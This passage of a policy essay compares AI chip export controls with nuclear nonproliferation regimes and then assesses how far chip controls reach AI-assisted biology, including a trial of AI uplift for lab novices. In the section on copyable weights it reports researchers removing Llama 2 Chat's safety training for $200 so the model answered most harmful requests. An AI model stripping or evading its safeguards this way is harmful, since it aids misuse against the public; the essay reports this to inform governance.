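Whether China stays behind depends largely on what it can make. McGuire calculates that Huawei produced at most 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, even if it made 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate. He expects that share to fall to 2% by 2027. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's when he wrote, and would be seventeen times as powerful in 2027 if both companies followed their published plans. Huawei's plans for 2026 included chips with a lower TPP than the 910C. McGuire suggests this may be because the existing 910Cs used dies made by TSMC, which Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, could not match.

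SMIC is stuck at what the industry calls 7 nanometres, the generation of the A100. It got there in 2022, although experts had thought it couldn't get that far without EUV machines. It used older DUV machines to build up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. The extra steps take time and spoil more chips, so SMIC probably needs EUV to go much further economically.

Huawei is reportedly testing its own EUV machine. CSIS relays claims that Huawei aimed to produce 5-nanometre chips in 2026 and to manufacture in volume in 2027. In December 2025, Reuters reported more cautiously that a prototype in Shenzhen had generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and that the government's target was 2028. ASML took decades to turn EUV into a commercial product, but China already knows that the technique works and has hired some former ASML engineers.

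For now, memory may hold Huawei back more than processors do. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This suggests that the December 2024 controls on memory had an effect. But the Congressional Research Service found that CXMT, the leading Chinese developer of HBM, was still not on the US trade blacklist in September 2025 and could keep buying American chipmaking equipment.

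## How far AI chips resemble fissile material

Enriching uranium for a bomb takes specialised machines that few countries make, and training a frontier AI model takes specialised chips that even fewer countries can make. The argument is that suppliers who control this equipment can decide who gets the bomb or the model. Sastry and colleagues compare the two processes in an appendix. Enrichment and training are both long and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor them. Both lead to products with peaceful and harmful uses, and both have numerical measures of quality, such as the level of enrichment or a chip's operations per watt. Sastry and colleagues call the analogy imperfect but encouraging, since governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades.

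### A chip is a centrifuge

Some advocates compare chips with uranium itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sastry and colleagues are more exact. A chip is the place where the processing happens, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. Data passes through the chips as uranium passes through the centrifuges. The other counterparts follow from this:

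| Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Training data |
| Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Separative work (SWU) | Training compute (FLOP) |
| Highly enriched uranium | Model weights |

Nuclear suppliers can withhold both machines and uranium, and inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves a plant. In AI, suppliers can withhold only the machines. Developers collect much of their training data from the public internet, and the finished product is a file. The closest precedent for chip controls is therefore the control of centrifuges and their parts, which Pakistan and Iraq got around in the 1970s and 1980s.

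In one respect, chips give their supplier more lasting influence than centrifuges do. A state that has enriched enough uranium can scrap its centrifuges and still build a bomb, but a model needs chips every time someone uses it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has to run models, as well as how good the models are.

### Three proposals for a chip regime

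Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their scheme, a seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence that names the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit to check the chips' locations against the records. Tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, could monitor the chips between visits. Officials would also verify that owners had scrapped their old chips.

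The scheme is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. To restrain the great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, with each power ready to sabotage a rival's most threatening AI projects.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on Article III of the NPT. Its parties would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to comply with its safety rules. Belfield, who is also one of the authors of Sastry and colleagues' paper, would introduce the agreement in four phases:

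1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
2. Suppliers record each change of custody, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chips carry security features, such as location verification or limits on networking.
4. Suppliers withhold chips from countries that do not take part.

The registry could start with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). The Chip Security Act would cover part of the third phase.

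A third group of proposals would use chips to stop dangerous training everywhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" made up of export controls, production quotas, a global registry and limits built into the hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. He wants to keep open the option of a regime that would ban training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Such a regime would go well beyond any supplier group, since even the Nuclear Suppliers Group never limited what its nuclear-armed members did at home.

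Terrorists, unregulated countries and the leading AI companies are very different targets, and some objections to the analogy apply much more to one than to another.

### Fifty-nine makers or one

Sastry and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Doyle that found between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Some steps in making a chip have only one manufacturer. Belfield adds that the key firms are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so very few governments need to agree.

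The comparison makes chips look easier to control, partly because it sets the whole nuclear dual-use list against only the chipmaking steps with the fewest suppliers. But a country that wants to make its own frontier chips needs every step, so a refusal at one of them can be enough to stop it. Suppose that each maker, independently, has a 90% chance of turning away an illicit buyer. A buyer who depends on a single maker fails 90% of the time. If there are six makers, the chance that all of them refuse is 53%, and if there are 59 it is about 0.2%. The real odds of stopping a buyer of nuclear goods are better than this, since makers in the same country follow the same rules and governments tell each other about refusals, but a monopoly still makes a supplier regime much easier to run.

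A buyer of finished chips doesn't face that monopoly, because any trader or data centre with spare chips can sell them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay by guest contributors, cites large-scale smuggling as evidence that chips are much harder to keep from buyers than uranium or plutonium. It also predicts that chipmaking will not stay concentrated, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up.

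Belfield replies that the chip supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that rivals have failed to break into it despite its high profit margins. Barnett also thinks the concentration will last for some time, because new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature. He considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. The history of the centrifuge gives some support to both sides. Kemp found that ordinary workshops became able to make the basic centrifuge because its design stayed the same while their tools improved. Chipmakers keep improving their chips, so a country that learns to make the chips of 2022 is still behind. This matters only if it needs the newest chips for what it wants to do.

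### No radiation, but a large electricity bill

Because chips are not radioactive, they are harder to detect at ports and borders than nuclear material, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and shielding can hide it.

A large data centre is easier to find than a centrifuge plant because it uses far more electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily spot undeclared data centres. Barnett notes that relatively few large sites hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

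A small share of a very large stock may be enough for a dangerous training run. If officials lost track of 1% of the 14.3 million AI chips that CSIS projected for the United States, 143,000 chips would be missing. If they were as good as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

Inspectors also learn less inside a data centre. In an enrichment plant, they can wipe a surface and tell from a few uranium particles how far the operators have enriched the material. A chip carries no such trace of the models it has trained. Belfield describes a proposed substitute in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. Barnett says that if states did not trust such methods, they could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it,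 but they would lose the economic benefits of running models.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several express doubt that anyone could verify limits on AI software. In a more hopeful one, Baker concludes that the problem might shrink to a size nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focused on chips and developed verification methods in advance.

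### The compute a model needs

The separative work needed for 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium is the same in 2026 as it was in 1975, because it depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235. A better bomb design can use less uranium, but only up to a point. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient designs and training methods.

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls each year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that an influential 2024 study found a rate of 2.83-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found higher but broadly consistent rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to sixfold. *From AGI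 to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold but uses threefold in its own calculations to be conservative. Barnett gives a range of threefold to 60-fold.

The withdrawn American rule on model weights used a figure of 10^26 FLOP for training. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell by a factor of three each year, it would be 10^26 / 3^3 FLOP after three years. If it fell by a factor of six each year, it would be 10^26 / 6^3 FLOP. The table also shows how many H100s could do the training in 90 days at 30% of their peak speed, the efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume.

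| | Today | After three years at 3× | After three years at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| H100s for 90 days | 43,000 | 1,600 | 200 |

Centrifuges also improved, by about 15% a year at Urenco between the early 1970s and 2004. At that rate, a state would need about a third fewer centrifuges for the same enrichment after three years. Better centrifuges are comparable to better chips, whose computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year according to *From AGI to ASI*, but enrichment has no equivalent of better algorithms. Together, better chips and algorithms would make a given AI capability about 90 times cheaper over three years, even at the lower rate.

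Sastry and colleagues reply that the compute needed falls only for a fixed level of capability. The leading developers also use better algorithms, and they keep buying more chips. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, by multiplying the growth in spending (2.5-fold), computing power per dollar (1.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold). At that rate, a leading developer would have about 1,400 times as much effective compute after three years. A country that learned of every new algorithm but could buy no new chips would have only 27 times as much. If the two had started level, the developer would then have about 50 times as much as the country.

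This reply works if the aim is to keep a rival behind. It does little to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, who would not need the best model if last year's could do what they wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues propose other measures for that purpose, such as protecting model weights and making models refuse harmful requests.

Another reply is that small developers may not benefit fully from the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer with 200 chips might get much less than the 216-fold gain in the table. However, the evidence is partly extrapolated and does not cover the reasoning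 models that came later.

Regulators could also keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust it whenever a new model matches an old one's test results with less compute. But each reduction would extend controls to more and smaller clusters, and Barnett expects the approach to fail altogether if one consumer graphics card ever becomes enough. He therefore also wants limits on research, which might involve tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

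### A product that anyone can copy

The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. A portable drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in just over two hours. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Information about bomb design has spread, but few new states have acquired nuclear weapons, because a state with a blueprint still needs fissile material, whereas someone with a model's weights has the finished product. In this respect, weights are closer to a microbial culture, since a buyer with one copy does not need the supplier again.

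A supplier can attach conditions to a reactor and send inspectors to see that the buyer keeps them. Conditions on published weights are much weaker. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. Governments also cannot easily undo a release. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could check its account against the remaining uranium, but Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a model.

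How much this weakens chip controls depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best private ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, wrote that many models just one generation behind the frontier were free to download. Belfield, writing the same month, estimated that generations were one to two years apart, so the lag was then probably about that long. It can shrink quickly if one well-equipped company publishes its best model, and chip exporters have no say in that.

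Private weights may also be stolen. Belfield notes that RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI developers, and that no company had reached the third when he wrote. A company at that level could probably withstand criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not a leading intelligence service.

Copying model weights is less of a problem for chip controls when the buyer is a large country. Someone with a few chips can run a few copies of a model, which may be all a terrorist needs. A government that wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces needs data centres full of chips, even if the weights are free. Chip controls may also make open-weight models lag further behind the best models. Several of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and DeepSeek has said that a shortage of computing power holds it back. If Chinese companies had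 fewer chips, they would probably publish weaker models.

### Far more customers

Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, whereas companies in almost every industry have a use for AI. Governments can also control uranium without monitoring electricity users. A data centre's customers may use the same chips for anything from drug research to fraud, so a regime could separate good uses from bad only by checking what each customer was doing.

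Klyman and Piliero argue that the nuclear analogy fails because a hard line separates peaceful from military nuclear technology, and AI has no such line. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. But an AI model that helps chemists design medicines could also help someone make a poison. The nuclear line is less firm than they suggest, however, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons.

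Supporters of chip controls reply that the controls would apply to a tiny part of the market. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A regime limited to them would not cover the chips in phones, laptops and cars. But the estimate predates the boom in AI data centres, and most companies and consumers who use AI depend on those few chips. AI chips may also not remain a separate category, since Sastry and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to training models on many linked gaming processors, with some loss of performance.

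Officials who license AI chips would still have an easier job than those who license biological equipment. Many hospitals and universities have a reason to buy a fermenter, but few organisations need 40,000 of the best AI chips. Large orders come from a short list of companies that officials can get to know. Customers who rent those chips by the hour are harder to judge.

### Partial success

Having one nuclear weapon, even an old and crude one, changes how other countries treat a state. AI Frontiers argues that the value of AI has no such threshold, because a country with somewhat worse models gets somewhat less from them. Hendrycks and colleagues liken the effect of compute on a model's ability to that of fissile material on a weapon's yield. The comparison leaves out the minimum amount of fissile material that any bomb requires, below which a state has no weapon. A developer with half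 as much compute can still build a model, though a weaker one.

A leaky regime is in some ways more useful for chips than for uranium, because chips have no threshold quantity. Suppliers who stop 95% of a country's illicit uranium purchases have still failed if the rest add up to 25 kg. Stopping the same share of its chip purchases leaves the country with far less computing power than it wanted, and some of that benefit remains however many chips get through later. American policy has partly worked this way, since the 2023 export limits let China have weaker chips.

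But the lack of a threshold also makes it hard to say what the controls are for. Nuclear suppliers could agree on stopping more countries from building a bomb, whereas chip suppliers would have to agree on how far behind a buyer should be and for how long, and each government might answer differently.

Some AI capabilities may have a threshold after all. Barnett worries about models that could automate AI research, because anyone with one could use it to develop something more dangerous. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. If such a threshold exists, a small leak of chips could matter as much as a small leak of uranium. Officials would also have trouble setting a limit in advance, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to reach the threshold.

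### The target as a supplier

The Soviet Union was America's main rival when the nuclear suppliers first met in 1975, but it was also one of the seven suppliers there. It already had the bomb, so the guidelines denied it nothing, and it wanted strict rules for everyone else. American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, which wants the chips and is learning to make its own. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI in 2024.

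CoCom, the Western allies' export committee during the Cold War, is a closer precedent for the current controls. Its members didn't need the consent of the Soviet Union, which was the target, but they had to agree among themselves and keep their technological lead, even though the controls gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to catch up. A Chinese company with chips to spare could sell them to any country that American officials had refused, as Gheorghe's theory of competing suppliers would predict.

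Belfield thinks an international AI agency is more likely to exclude China than include it, given the general hostility, China's objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. He argues that his agreement would still treat China better than present policy, since it would offer a way to qualify for chips. China would have to believe that offer, but by Belfield's own account the controls have so far aimed to limit what adversaries, China in particular, can buy or build.

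Hendrycks and colleagues argue that neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have dangerous AI, just as neither wants them to have fissile material. This shared interest is a better parallel with 1975, because both powers would be restricting others. Acting on it would require China to control its own exports, and perhaps the weights its companies publish, but would not require the United States to sell China anything.

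A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, suggests that such an agreement may be some way off. It finds that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw an advantage in stopping nuclear weapons from spreading further. The American plan of 1946 for international ownership had failed because Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz also finds that there is no agreement about the dangers of AI like the one Hiroshima created about nuclear weapons.

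Hatz thinks the analogy is still useful despite such differences. In her view, researchers can learn from what failed, borrow concepts such as deterrence and take bold proposals more seriously because governments once considered similar ones. Her defence is reasonable, but her selection of works favours it. She included only works that use nuclear history to offer lessons for AI, so she was unlikely to include writers who think the analogy has nothing to teach.

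### What the buyers are offered

The NPT gave most countries a reason to accept controls. Those that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons could still have reactors, fuel and electricity, because Article IV preserved their right to civil nuclear technology and committed the parties that had this technology to share it.

Belfield would offer countries access to the chips themselves, which he thinks would be a strong incentive because chips are hard to stockpile. A kilogram of highly enriched uranium will be as useful in 50 years as it is now, but a chip falls behind within a few years, so a country has to stay on good terms with its suppliers. His international agency would also promote research and share benefits. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz describes, is based on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits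 widely and together keep chips and other essential inputs from countries that did not join.

None of these is yet a standing offer. The Biden administration's worldwide rule, which specified how much most countries could buy, came closest, but the Trump administration withdrew it. Since then, buyers have faced licences, tariffs and conditions that can change within months. When the United States suspended new enrichment contracts in 1974, it gave customers a reason to look elsewhere, and a country that doubts its supply of American chips has the same reason to look to China.

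The chip bargain also has a flaw that the nuclear one largely avoided. A reactor is useful without an enrichment plant, so suppliers could sell one and withhold the other. Chip suppliers would have to offer as a reward the same good they want to restrict. The closest equivalent to selling reactor fuel is renting out computing power or access to a finished model while the supplier keeps the hardware. Suppliers can then cut off anyone who breaks the rules, which reassures Washington but worries governments whose hospitals and banks rely on the service. Belfield expects that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent limits on their access. Some would also object, as countries did to the NPT, to a permanent division between those allowed the technology and those not.

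### Uranium or microbe?

Chips and the models trained on them get different ratings on the five tests used earlier to compare nuclear and biological goods. As before, the ratings are rough judgements.

| Test | AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Nearer to nuclear goods in large data centres, nearer to biology in small shipments | Nearer to biology |
| Excludability | Nearer to nuclear goods | Nearer to biology once the weights are public or stolen |
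| Quantifiability | Nearer to nuclear goods, but a given quantity achieves more each year | Nearer to biology |
| Concentrated supply | More concentrated than nuclear dual-use goods | Between the two, with few developers at the frontier and more just behind |
| Agreement on whom to refuse | Nearer to biology | Nearer to biology |

The chip suppliers, like the members of the Australia Group, mostly agree with one another, partly because neither group includes China. But the chip controls are aimed at China, while the Australia Group was not set up to keep biotechnology from it.

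Chip controls are therefore likely to delay the spread of a capability more than prevent it. Supporters and critics of the analogy largely agree on this. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may affect when a capability becomes available more than whether it does, and AI Frontiers says that export controls provide a period of time before competitors catch up. How long the delay lasts depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. For example, BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access sets its limit at about 750 H100s. If a model takes 43,000 H100s to train in 90 days, 750 could train it in the same time after about 3.7 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or after 2.3 years if it increases sixfold each year.

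## What chip controls can reach in AI-assisted biology

BIS's limit on remote access, about 750 H100s, is tiny for a general AI model but large for a model of proteins or DNA.

Chips could in principle provide the supply bottleneck that biology lacks. If people who wanted to misuse biology came to depend on AI, and AI depended on chips that very few companies make, suppliers would have a concentrated input to control.

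Whether chip controls work depends on what the chips are used for. Training a frontier general model, the kind behind a chatbot, takes a very large number of chips. Training a specialist model on biological data takes far fewer, and running a model someone else has trained may take only one.

### How much compute biological models take

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has compiled a database of 1,196 biology models, nearly all released since September 2024. The compute figures, available for only a small subset, range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs in biology still use about a hundredth of the compute used to train frontier general models.

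RoseTTAFold, a popular program that predicts how proteins fold, took four weeks to train on eight Nvidia V100 chips. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) estimates that the training used no more than 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP and cost about $10,000. Evo 2, a DNA model at the other end of the range, has 40 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that its developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data, so Evo 2 took roughly 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12), or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

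To convert these figures into chip counts, suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. (Sastry and colleagues assume a more cautious 30%.) A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, which is about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for a month.

A frontier general model might take 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Two public models had passed 10^26 by April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), and the compute used in frontier runs grows several-fold each year. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 14.5 million chip-days, so a developer would need about 500,000 chips to finish it in a month.

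| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100 chip-days | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | 3.7 × 10^20 | 11 | 20 minutes |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | 6 × 10^23 | 17,000 | 23 days |
| Large biological model | 10^24 | 29,000 | 39 days |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 62,500 | 83 days |
| Frontier general model | 5 × 10^26 | 14.5 million | 53 years |

A Chinese company that stayed within BIS's limit could therefore train a model as large as Evo 2 in about three months. It could also train the model in China on chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell there. The 10^24 run would take about 6,700 H20s for a month, and CSIS projected that China would have 1.9 million H20-class chips by the end of 2025.

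### General models

Chip controls are most likely to work on frontier general models. A terrorist group could not buy and hide hundreds of thousands of chips. A large state might get enough chips despite the controls. The median estimate of a year's smuggling into China is 140,000 H100s, which could finish the frontier run in about 100 days if they were all in one place.

Delaying general models could also limit what people get out of specialist ones. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, which uses a general language model to plan gene-editing work and run other software. Junior researchers used it to carry out successful experiments. Newcomers get more out of a specialist model when they have a capable general model to operate it, so delaying the general model may matter even when the specialist one is free to download.

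American export controls apply to foreign buyers of chips, but several leading general models come from American companies, and anyone those companies accept as a customer can use the models without importing a chip. Aum Shinrikyo exposed a similar gap in the Australia Group's controls by buying most of its supplies inside a member state.

The number of developers with enough compute is also likely to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* extrapolates to between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. The compute needed for any given capability is falling too, so controls on training only delay the spread of general models.

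### Specialist models

A chip regime that covered specialist models would have to monitor very small clusters. RoseTTAFold's developers used V100s, 2017 chips that are too weak for the 2023 export rule to cover. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* concludes that controlling compute is impractical for most such tools.

The developers are scattered too. Universities produce most of the publicly documented models, whereas a few companies dominate frontier language models. One in five models in Epoch AI's database is fine-tuned, which means that its developers took an existing model and trained it a little further on their own data. This usually takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. Fifty-eight of the fine-tuned models started from ESM-2, a model of protein sequences.

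Epoch AI thinks progress in biological AI depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for misuse. Governments could try to control the data instead, but much of it is already public. The Protein Data Bank, a free archive of molecular structures, is the most common source, used for 159 models. Developers can leave sensitive data out of training, as Evo 2's did, but someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to restore at least some of the missing ability.

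#### The 2023 reporting threshold

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 set a separate compute threshold for biology. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025).

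The lower threshold covered the largest biological models and missed most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* points out that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded it by a factor of six. That model's developers were Chinese, though, so they probably had no duty to report to Washington. RoseTTAFold fell below the threshold by a factor of about 270. Officials could have lowered the threshold further, but then university groups with eight old chips would have had to report. Officials would also have learned only that a model existed, since the order did not require a licence to train one.

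Compute controls could become more relevant if biological models keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading protein language models has grown 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, it would rise from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in about three and a half years. The estimate is very uncertain, and its range of two- to sixfold annual growth implies anything from two and a half to nearly seven years. Compute for more specialised protein models has grown more slowly, at 2.2-fold a year. Growth was faster for both kinds before the early 2020s, a slowdown that Villalobos and Atanasov also describe. Even if the largest models reach frontier scale, a regime that could detect them would still miss smaller models, which may be capable enough to enable harm.

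### Models that already exist

Stopping chip sales does nothing about a model that people have already downloaded. In Epoch AI's database, about 23% of biology models have open weights, and 58% come with public code for running them. Many are small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

Developers don't seem to have been more careful with the riskier tools. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. It found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how freely available it was. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

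The developer of a private model, by contrast, can refuse a request or close an account. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other biology models. It did not assess whether the safeguards work. Still, the figures suggest that developers already restrict the use of the models most exposed to chip controls, while most specialist models are subject to neither kind of control.

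### A trial with 153 novices

How much chip controls matter in biology depends on how much AI helps someone who wants to do harm. If the hard part of biology is tacit knowledge, good written answers from AI may not help much, as Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge*.

Yet AI models had become very good at questions meant to test practical knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores translate into results in the laboratory.

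Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks, from basic pipetting to growing cells, which together approximated a virology workflow. Nobody taught them how to do the work, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

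The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference was not statistically significant either.

#### What a null result can rule out

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

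They therefore pooled the five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is also consistent with AI having no effect or even making success less likely, and this analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because it was chosen after the fact. The upper end of the interval is the most useful part, because it makes a very large effect from those models unlikely. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

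The trial also fits poorly with the simplest version of the tacit knowledge argument. Growing cells was expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on technique and judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the people without AI learned to do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People may be able to learn some of what specialists call tacit knowledge from video, even if text does not convey it.

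Because the laboratory was fully equipped, participants did not have to buy anything or explain to a supplier why they wanted it, which is the obstacle a supplier regime is supposed to create. They also did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, which the state programmes Ouagrham-Gormley studied had great trouble doing, even with far more skilled staff.

### Newer models and robots

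The trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and participants got GPT-5 only in the final weeks. All of these models were more than a year old by late 2026, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

The closest thing to an update is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), which re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. Part of the barrier in 2025 was therefore bad advice, which developers can fix, so the null result is a poor guide to what current models would do. But better advice does not guarantee better results in the lab. In another 2026 study that Chan and colleagues describe, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but all the tasks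 were on a computer.

Automation might let a beginner do laboratory work without manual skill. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. But the beginner would have to own such a laboratory or persuade its operator to take the job, and the operator could ask questions, as a licensing officer does.

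Chan and colleagues expect a lone individual to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help from AI, and to remain short of practical skill. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool their skills and equipment. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, though even a small improvement in a state's abilities could matter more. Chip controls fit this pattern badly because they mostly affect states, while individuals and small groups can use models that somebody else has trained.

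More success in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an attack in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied success fivefold. This is only a judgement, but it fits the history of biological weapons, in which few people who might have had the means also had the motive.

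### Controls on access

Governments have begun to look at who can use a model rather than who can buy a chip. In November 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind also plans to offer trusted access to its frontier and specialist science models through its work with the lab. Trusted access lets a developer give approved researchers abilities that it withholds from the public. This works only if the developer keeps the weights private, and most specialist models come from universities that have no staff to vet users.

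A check on physical materials works whether or not a model's weights are public. The United States has issued new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A DNA company can examine an order and its customer without knowing which model the customer used or how many chips it was trained on.
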